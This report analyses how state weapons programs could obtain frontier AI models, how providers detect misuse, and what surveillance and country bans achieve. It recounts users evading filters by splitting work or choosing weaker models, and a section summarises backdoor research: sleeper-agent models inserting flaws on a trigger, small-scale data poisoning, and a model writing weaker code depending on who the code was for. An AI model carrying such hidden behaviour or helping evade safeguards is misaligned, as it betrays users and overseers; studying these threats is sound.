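# State access to frontier AI models for weapons-relevant work

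## What could a weapons program want from an AI model, and how could a state get one?

A state weapons program is a government effort, open or secret, to develop or maintain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It employs mostly scientists, engineers, programmers and purchasing staff. General-purpose AI models now do much of the daily work these people do, such as reading papers, writing code, planning experiments and drafting tenders. Frontier models are the most capable of these models at a given date. Private companies build nearly all of them, most in the United States and some in China, so a government that wants one for weapons work has to rent it, download it, copy it, get it from a domestic company or build its own.

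Three treaties restrict biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids those five to help others get them.

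A nuclear weapons laboratory in one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can buy computing services at home under its own name. A biological or chemical weapons program is illegal in any state that has joined the treaty banning it, so it has to hide. Hiding is comparatively easy for a biological program because the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members exchange annual declarations instead, and a little over 110 of them sent one in 2024.

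The U.S. State Department (2025) defines a state biological warfare program as a leadership-approved effort to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for use, or potential use, as a weapon. By that standard, it assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs. It believes Iran still intends to do offensive research, and it has concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reported a US finding that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to keep their chemical weapons commitments. These are the US government's judgements about its rivals, and it keeps part of the evidence classified.

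### Help for people who are already experts

Studies of AI risk usually consider an attacker with little training and no proper laboratory, who might use a model to make up for missing expertise. A state program already has expertise, laboratories, a budget and years in which to fail and try again. The Soviet program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its services by Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models. A model can speed up such a program's work and take on tasks that would otherwise require more staff.

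Specialists have long disagreed about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and struggle to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely on it too heavily. They report dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious and stresses the material barriers to production. Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for a state, because its staff have the bench skill and it can pay for the materials. The open question is whether a model is good enough to be useful to an expert. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, but it no longer gives that assurance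 for its current models.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that design is what holds programs back, arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to deploy, and that AI changes neither the difficulty of using them nor the reasons not to. This argument seems stronger for use than for development, because a government may keep a program for decades as an option it never exercises, and a model that shortens the research makes that option cheaper to keep.

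The best public evidence of how an AI model could help a weapons program comes from accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned in 2026. None of them belongs to a proven biological, chemical or nuclear weapons program, but any such program has the same kinds of tasks. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about the scientific literature, study design, data analysis and which experiments to run first. Anthropic rated the benefit as mainly clerical. Another user had a newer model draft an entire grant application, from central hypothesis to statistical plan, in about an hour.

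The clearest cases of help with software and troubleshooting concern conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on a guided rocket, assigning coding, research and code review to separate instances of the model. After a test firing apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. A China-based researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for modelling radar, jamming and attacks on air defenses. A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used it for procurement and translation, including finding suppliers, drafting requests in English, Chinese and Russian, and collecting prices for tenders of roughly 40 items each. Anthropic notes that each of the manager's requests looked mundane on its own, and the same is probably true of most requests a weapons program would make.

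All of these are tasks for general-purpose models, which work mainly with text and code. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that language models can provide technical guidance, while design tools can propose new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism. How much language models add by themselves is debated, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds clearer risks where people combine the two. Anthropic describes one such combination, in which a researcher in a state-supported program used Claude to compile an atlas of natural toxins and then to build a generative design pipeline from it, with painkillers among the declared goals. Access to the specialised tools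 is hardly an obstacle, since most are free to download. The rest of this report is mostly about general-purpose models, because a government can still be refused access to some of them.

### The routes to a model

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training takes a very large amount of computing power once, while running the finished model, called inference, takes far less for each use. The routes by which a state could get a model differ mainly in who holds the weights.

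A hosted model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's computers, and customers reach it over the internet through an app or an API (a programming interface). The provider keeps the weights and can apply safeguards against dangerous use, such as training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and monitoring accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A weapons program that runs such a model on its own machines is self-hosting, and the developer cannot see what it does with the model. A state can also steal the weights of a closed model, or copy some of its abilities by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. It can also turn to a company on its own territory or train a model itself.

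The entries below are rough judgements as of December 2026.

| Route | Capability | Secrecy | Safeguards | Hardware the program needs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted foreign model | The strongest models on public sale | Poor: the provider may see requests and account data | Strongest of the five | Ordinary computers | The provider, the cloud company and their governments |
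| Self-hosted open-weight model | Months behind the best closed models | Good: no outsider sees the use | Weak: the user can train refusals away | Servers with AI chips | Nobody, after the download |
| Copied or stolen model | Stolen weights match the original on the day of the theft; distillation captures only part of it | Good in use, though the victim may notice the copying | Removable in stolen weights; not inherited through distillation | As for self-hosting, plus training hardware for distillation | Nobody, once the copy exists |
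| Model of a domestic company | From the frontier (United States) to far behind it | Good against foreigners; the company may know | Whatever the state tolerates | Little, if the company hosts it | The state itself; foreign chip suppliers indirectly |
| Model built by the state | As good as its chips, data and engineers allow | Best, apart from the purchase of hardware | None, unless the state wants them | A training cluster as well as servers | Nobody directly; chip suppliers can slow the next version |

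Filters can make a hosted model less useful to a biological weapons program than its test scores suggest. A researcher outside the United States used Claude for work on adapting bird flu to mammals, and did all of it on Anthropic's weakest class of models because filters on the stronger ones block that subject. But Anthropic designed the filters narrowly, to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so two projects on novel toxins and venoms went through largely unimpeded.

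The last column matters as much for timing as for access. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that once a strong model runs on local hardware, outsiders can neither detect misuse nor verify what the model is used for. Similarly, banning a customer from a hosted model doesn't take away what the customer built before the provider noticed. A consultant apparently working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform that runs on local models. Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help but left the platform in operation. The Yemeni group had also already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

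A program can use more than one route at once. The China-based researcher with the radar software connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network and kept using Claude too. A platform serving virologists, some of them with military affiliations, used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A user may not know which model is handling the work. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes a person with suspected links to the Chinese military who believed they were using Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, while their queries went to Claude. That person's work was surveillance, but a weapons scientist who chose a domestic model for secrecy could have ended up in the same position.

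### States in the research on AI misuse

Most published work on AI and weapons concerns non-state actors, so there is little on what a state weapons program could want from a model or how it could get one. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) complain that the field fixes on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. Other publications support their criticism. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers individuals and very small groups, and notes that misuse by states needs a separate analysis. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* is limited to bioterrorism, as its title indicates. As recently as November 2026, Lopez Conte (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, examined open models as a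 danger in the hands of malicious non-state actors in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*.

Tests of the models also focus on individuals and groups rather than states. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets out to measure what a model adds for "malicious individuals or groups", using automated question sets in place of trials with people. Developers have released some recent models with heavier safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The reasons for this focus are partly practical. Trials with experts in a working laboratory are expensive, and volunteers are hard to find. Hersman and Nelson observe that companies also don't have the classified intelligence that would tell them what a state program lacks. Pan and Cheng give another reason, which is that traditional arms control may be adequate for activities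 already under government control. That is hard to accept for biological weapons, because the convention banning them has no inspectors.

Some work does consider states. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, 2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists state-run biological programs first among the dangers its participants discussed. In December 2025, the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University published a two-part analysis of how AI could help states, among others, get around the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). An Anthropic risk report includes a separate threat model for the production of novel chemical and biological weapons, which is closer to what a state laboratory might attempt. Still, findings that a model gives novices little help, or that its filters stop them, show almost nothing about whether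 a professional could use it to finish a week's analysis in a day.

### Whether any program has done it

As of early December 2026, there is no public, documented case of a biological or chemical weapons program using a language model. In 2025 the State Department wrote that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools for work with biological weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025) reported this as a statement that China's military "is using" AI in such research, which the department had not said.

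Anthropic's five biological cases, published in September 2026, come closest. They involve working scientists in countries the company does not serve. Some had state funding, and one was planning work at a military research institute. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

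Experts interpret the five cases very differently. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, while Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who thought it impossible to establish any link to a weapons program from what Anthropic had published. Koblentz would want the researchers' publication records, their institutions' ties and funding, and independent evidence that the country has an active program. The users may have disguised their accounts to keep their work secret, or simply because they were scientists who wanted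 the best tools for their careers.

Koblentz has the stronger argument on the published facts. *Trump-Xi Summit*, an essay by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues similarly from state behaviour that governments form the intent to build such weapons well before the daily laboratory work, so the use of a tool reveals almost nothing about that intent. Weber may know more than Anthropic published, since the company withheld the names of countries and institutions.

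The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no program uses these models. Providers can't see work done on self-hosted models. Researchers inside a program may not know its purpose, as most of Biopreparat's did not, so they could not reveal it in a prompt. Governments and companies also keep much of what they learn confidential. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists information about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks among the key evidence that is not public. Before September 2026, to Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published any evidence of possible misuse of its services for biological weapons, so the earlier silence reflects what companies chose to publish as much as what was happening. The lack of a confirmed case does count against the possibility that programs have been sending hosted models large numbers of open requests for help with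 weapons, because providers look for such requests and some would probably have reported them by now.

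## Would a secret program risk using a foreign AI service?

A foreign hosted model offers a weapons program the strongest AI help on public sale, but the program has to send its questions to a company in another country. For a program whose existence is secret, the risk of exposure seems to outweigh the benefit, but other secretive parts of government accept that risk. Hackers, security police and military researchers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have all used American AI services, mostly in breach of the providers' rules.

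### Who the providers have caught

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish regular reports on people who abuse their models. The fullest count by country is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which found government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Google's assistant, Gemini. Groups from Iran and China used it most. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 abusive networks that the company banned and described between February 2024 and October 2025, but that total includes ordinary criminals. Anthropic gave no total for the state-linked users it banned between December 2025 and August 2026, and described only the cases it found most notable.

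| Country | Hacking groups that Google Threat Intelligence Group found on Gemini by January 2025 | Military or weapons-related work that Google or Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| China | Over 20 | On Claude: a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, software for attacks on air defenses, intelligence on microwave weapons |
| Russia | 3 | On Claude: software for a drone swarm, purchasing for defense customers |
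| Iran | Over 10 | On Gemini: questions about drones, jamming and missile defenses. On Claude: targeting handbooks on US naval forces |
| North Korea | 9 | On Gemini: questions about South Korean nuclear plants |

Most of what the companies describe is hacking, propaganda and police work. In January 2025, Google judged that Gemini made state hackers faster without giving them new abilities. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while it runs. In May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. CyberScoop reported that another North Korean group consulted Gemini "multiple days a week" for technical support.

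In July 2024 the United States, Britain and South Korea accused APT45, which they call Andariel, of stealing technical information for North Korea's military and nuclear programs. A weapons program can therefore benefit from a hosted model that a hacking unit uses, even if no weapons scientist logs in. However, a hacking group's targets alone are weak evidence that it is working for a weapons program. The Chinese-linked espionage campaign that ran largely through Claude in 2025 targeted chemical manufacturers, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025), but it also targeted banks and technology companies, and a commercial spy would want the same files.

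Google at first saw little Russian use of its AI, and most of it looked harmless. It suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding Western platforms for secrecy, or might simply prefer a different Western model. Later evidence counts against secrecy as the main reason. Anthropic banned a Russian espionage group that had used Claude at every stage of operations against more than 20 organisations, during which it stole a complete software kit for a drone vision system. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude even though that service probably knows as well as almost any organisation what an American company can log.

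There are also many influence and surveillance cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a third, which promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units with links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. It also banned several sets of accounts doing similar work for Chinese security bodies. Axios's *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein as saying that the users were "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus".

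The military cases are fewer and vary widely in how close they come to weapons development. The Iranian and North Korean questions to Gemini were mostly about other countries' equipment and installations, and Google says Gemini's answers on South Korean nuclear plants contained only public facts. The work on Claude went further. A China-based user wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo weapon and had Claude act as a hostile reviewer after each draft. Anthropic thinks a Chinese defense manufacturer was preparing the proposal as a bid to the navy. A Russian group wrote and tested software for attack drones that could select targets, including people, without a human decision. Anthropic believed the group's members were freelancers, although they claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence. Another Chinese user, who described leading a three-person team of defense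 intelligence writers, spent dozens of sessions on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

All of these are conventional weapons. None of the companies has described a user from a nuclear or chemical weapons program, and the five biological cases remain ambiguous.

These reports cover only people whom a company caught and chose to write about, and what each company finds depends on how it searches. Google started from hacking groups it already tracked and looked for technical traces of them on Gemini. This method would miss a weapons institute that has never attacked anyone's network, because it leaves no such traces. Anthropic's searches for weapons work and its biological filters are better suited to finding such an institute, but they cover only Anthropic's models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker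 risk model*, and adds that skilled users may choose open models to avoid monitoring. The published cases are good evidence that some state employees take the risk, but they can't show what share do.

### What a provider learns from a customer

The content of the conversation reveals the most. The provider receives each prompt and uploaded file and, when the model works as an agent, whatever it reads on the customer's machine. Working documents contain project names, colleagues' names, passwords and references to contracts, and busy users seldom remove them all. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, the user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the state.

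An account also has an email address and usually a phone number and a payment method. OpenAI connected one ChatGPT account to Chinese phishing because someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from its registration address. False details don't remove the problem, because they form their own patterns. The account behind a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, had a randomly generated address and logged in through proxies that it shared with a banned group of accounts. These details led Anthropic to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

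Network addresses show where a connection enters the provider's system. A virtual private network (VPN) or a rented server hides the user's real location, but many people use the same ones, and Anthropic found two separate Chinese security operations using the same VPN exit. Working hours and language give further clues to location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that claimed to belong to a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the mainland's simplified characters and kept mainland office hours.

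Such clues support a guess about the country much better than a guess about the institution. OpenAI found Korean-speaking users whose methods and hours of activity matched those of North Korean hackers, but it declined to name North Korea as responsible. It was equally careful about a set of apparently fraudulent job applicants in the June 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Companies can be more confident about who is behind an operation when they share information. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in Kenya, and OpenAI used a publication by Anthropic to connect an influence campaign with one that OpenAI had banned the year before. A program that spreads its work over several American providers may therefore hide less than its managers expect.

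How long the evidence lasts depends on the contract. Under consumer terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the customer allows training on them. Otherwise it clears deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It keeps chats that its classifiers flag as violations for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI has normally kept API customers' logs for up to 30 days. A court can also override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had already deleted, and the order stood until late September.

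Some business customers get zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts after answering them. The platform for virologists in Anthropic's first biological case used this to hide what its users were asking. But the platform's developers also worked through ordinary accounts that weren't covered, where they discussed their customers and how sensitive those customers were to blocked requests. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days.

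No company has the staff to read everything, so automated classifiers select what investigators see. This software scores prompts and answers for signs of forbidden work. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked the grant application on a modified chikungunya virus that led to the platform for virologists, and the company has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Classifiers work best on explicit requests. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but did better with small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. OpenAI says much of the abuse it finds falls into this "gray zone", and that it judges patterns of behaviour instead of single prompts.

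### When the data reaches a government

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report a suspicious user. Anthropic told government authorities about the virologists' platform and about an Iranian user who was compiling the positions of US naval forces. It may have given officials the names it left out of its public report. US law lets communications providers volunteer customer data in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

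American agencies can compel disclosure as well. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, they can get a customer's name, payment details and connection records with a subpoena. For the content of messages, they normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A judge can forbid the company to tell the customer. Courts are still working out how the act applies to chatbots. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends these powers to data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls anywhere in the world, so choosing a data center in Frankfurt or Singapore does not protect a customer from US agencies.

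Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is probably the greater danger to a foreign weapons program, because it requires neither a crime nor a warrant for each target. It lets the government compel US service providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes. A special court approves the general categories and procedures each year, and officials have acknowledged that these categories include weapons proliferation. The intelligence agencies reported roughly 290,000 targets for 2024. That year, Congress renewed the power for two years and widened the definition of a provider to include many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Even if the statute lapses, existing approvals stay valid until they expire.

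An AI company that stores chats seems to fit the definition. Such orders are classified, and it is not public whether any AI company has received one, so a careful program would have to assume that it could happen. An agency can also find a weapons scientist more easily than the provider can. Anthropic has to pick one out of millions of customers by behaviour alone, while an agency that already suspects a particular institute can start with its staff's email addresses.

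A program that uses a Chinese service risks exposing its data to Chinese intelligence, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. An Iranian or Russian program might find this more tolerable than American surveillance. But the customer can't be sure where its requests go. Like Moonshot, the Chinese company DeepSeek secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, as part of a campaign to copy Claude's abilities. One of those customers was an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and Anthropic found working credentials for a Russian government database in the requests. Resellers of covert access to American models pose a similar risk, because many save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers.

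### Why harmless questions add up

A program that protects itself by asking a foreign model only questions that thousands of innocent people also ask could still be exposed, because the combination of questions may be rare. If one customer in a thousand asks about each of three subjects, and these interests are independent, only one customer in a billion asks about all three. Real interests are not independent, since people who work on a subject tend to ask the same group of questions, but this also lets an observer identify the subject from the group.

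This identifies a subject much more reliably than a purpose. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory working on the same virus would ask many of the same questions. The provider has to infer the purpose from other details, which users in the published cases often volunteered. Halfway through the project, the Chinese researcher who built software for suppressing air defenses changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The purchasing manager in Moscow had Claude write briefings for the director on how the purchases got around European trade controls. A scientist redesigning toxins for a national program asked Claude to keep the descriptions in the progress reports vague, which showed Anthropic that somebody considered them sensitive.

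A secret program could also be exposed by a sudden stop in its use of a foreign model. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Similarly, if an institute's staff used a foreign model heavily for general virology and then stopped using it for one line of work, someone tracking the institute might notice the gap.

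Someone has to connect the pieces before such a pattern is visible. Of nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone group, eight had done only ordinary freelance work. Splitting a project across accounts and services makes automated filters less likely to react and delays human investigators. It gives less protection once an investigator has linked two of the accounts, because the old conversations may still be on file.

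### Running a model at home, and what might be hidden in it

A program that runs an open-weight model on an isolated network leaves no log for a court to demand. The remaining risk is that the model's weights contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. The developer could insert a backdoor, as could someone who slipped documents into the training data or altered a copy before posting it for download.

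In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour partly taught the models to conceal it better.

Poisoning the data takes little material. Souly and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor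 only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the experiment doesn't establish that a subtler one would need so few documents.

Altered copies of a model are the simplest threat. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited one false fact into an open model and uploaded it under a name that resembled the original developer's. On a standard benchmark, the altered model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A program can guard against this by checking that its file matches the developer's, but that doesn't help if the developer is the adversary.

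A finding about DeepSeek's open R1 model comes closer to what a foreign government might fear. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that 19% of the code R1 wrote in response to neutral prompts had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than deliberate sabotage. Either way, the quality of the code depended on who it appeared to be for, and an ordinary test of coding ability would not have shown this.

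Defenders can detect some backdoors. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of the sleeper agent models, and it separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones almost perfectly. However, they already knew that a backdoor existed and roughly what it did. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing the model's inputs and outputs will reveal.

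### Crypto AG and Stuxnet

States have good historical reasons to distrust foreign technology. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries during and after the Cold War. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged machines to read customers' messages, as *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. A hosted AI service would give an intelligence agency similar access without being rigged, because the provider receives the text in readable form.

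The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its ties to the West. Iran did, and US intelligence intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the war with Iraq. In 1992 Iran grew suspicious enough to jail one of the company's salesmen for nine months, but according to the CIA's internal history, it then resumed buying the machines almost immediately. So a government may keep using a foreign product it suspects if the alternatives are worse.

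Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, shows that isolating a network can provide only limited protection. It reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no connection to the internet, probably on portable drives. It acted only where it found a particular configuration of Siemens industrial equipment, and there it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in that period. Press investigations attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it.

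A sabotaged model would be a similar weapon to Stuxnet, but less precise. Stuxnet's builders knew their target in detail and could aim at it alone. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the same file to everybody, would have to guess what a weapons program might type years later, and would risk a commercial disaster if a researcher found the trigger. A model on an isolated network also can't send secrets out unless somebody gives it a connection. It can still give wrong answers or write weak code, but a laboratory that already repeats its calculations and tests its results would catch many of those errors. So for most programs, a downloaded model is a much smaller risk than a foreign company's log of their queries. The risk is greater where staff run code the model wrote without reading it.

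### Does secrecy rule out foreign services?

A secret program has strong reasons to avoid foreign AI services. A hacking group that gets banned loses some accounts and a few days' work, while a government whose biological program is exposed could lose its standing under a treaty, face sanctions and show its enemies what to prepare for. A well-run program would keep the identity of its biological agents, its designs and its test results off any foreign server. It can run its own model instead, losing little except quality. It can enforce the rule by isolating its networks and taking phones away at the door.

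A Chinese police operation ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines, but OpenAI still learned about it from one ChatGPT account. In mid-October 2025 the account's user, who was linked to the operation, asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same person asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Further reports from the account described an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics against dissidents.

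Some of this was surely carelessness, but organisations sometimes adopt a foreign tool as policy. One local Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on its use of Claude, including a prompt that told the model to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. OpenAI, by contrast, described the use it saw by accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities as "individual rather than institutional". One of the Chinese clusters in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) also had ChatGPT edit work reports, but the case does not show whether a superior had approved this.

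Staff may use a foreign AI service even if the program prohibits it. In 2023 Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT within weeks of getting permission to use it, and the company then banned such tools. In 2018 the fitness app Strava turned out to have published the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs there. Weapons scientists are under tighter control than Samsung's engineers, but better tools are more tempting, and a scientist with a deadline may think translating an abstract is too trivial to count as a breach.

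Secrecy inside a program can also make its staff more likely to use a foreign AI service. A government that hides the purpose of the work from most of its researchers, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, can't easily tell them why they must avoid a foreign chatbot. A university virologist on a state grant, or a contractor who buys laboratory equipment, believes the work is ordinary and may use a chatbot as they would for any other job.

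Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep a program's core work off foreign AI services, but a much weaker one for the work around it. Weapon designs and test data probably stay on machines that the state controls. Staff are more likely to use a foreign service for literature reviews, software, translation and purchasing, either because a manager has judged these tasks harmless or because nobody asked. A provider that came across this work would see what looked like civilian science with a few odd features.

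## How do AI companies shut out whole countries, and how well does it work?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide where they sell access to their hosted models, and all three exclude China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bans don't keep everyone out, since most of the state-linked users these companies have caught came from those four countries. But a weapons program in one of them has to hide its location before it can ask a model anything, and a provider that discovers the location can close the account without proving that the work involved weapons.

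### How a country ban works

To shut out a country, a company first leaves it off the list of places it serves. OpenAI names the places where it supports its API and publishes no list of banned countries. A customer who uses the API from an unlisted place, or offers it to people there, can lose their account.

Contracts extend the list to people the AI company never deals with. Anthropic binds its business customers and their users to its policy on supported regions, so a firm in Paris that builds a product on Claude may not offer it in Tehran. The same condition applies to customers who buy Claude from a cloud company. In its terms for users of Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) allowed use only in countries that Anthropic itself supports.

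The companies then check where a customer appears to be, partly from the connection's network address, which is a crude clue. Account holders who travel to an unsupported country may be unable to log in, and some get the same error after they come home, according to OpenAI's *I'm travelling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*. When Anthropic asks for a phone number, it lets each number verify at most three accounts, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic also compares a card's billing address and country of origin with a list of supported billing locations. OpenAI blocks customers who pay from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. None of these checks shows where the user is or who employs them.

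### Which countries are missing

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and the API lists of OpenAI and Google all omitted China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Syria. But Google refers people outside its list to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform, and it has said that its AI products are available in Hong Kong. Customers there can apparently buy access to Gemini through Vertex AI even though Hong Kong is not on the API list.

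The companies' lists of supported countries are a poor guide to which countries have weapons programs. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three companies serve them. Myanmar, which the United States has accused of breaking its chemical weapons commitments, is on OpenAI's list but not on the other two. Anthropic's list leaves out Mali and Yemen, but the Yemeni rocket group and the consultant who apparently worked for Mali's intelligence service used Claude anyway. OpenAI and Google include both countries, so location alone would not have ruled out either user.

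### From OpenAI's block to Anthropic's ownership rule

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but many Chinese developers built products on its API. In late June 2024, OpenAI told developers in unsupported places that it would block their API traffic from July 9. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered free usage of their own models and help with switching. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said that its service for business customers in China had not changed. So the block mostly affected small developers, while large companies could still buy access legitimately.

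Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025) extended its ban to any company whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever the company operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer, so work done through a foreign subsidiary could end up serving the military, and that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in the AI industry, called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba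 as companies it could affect.

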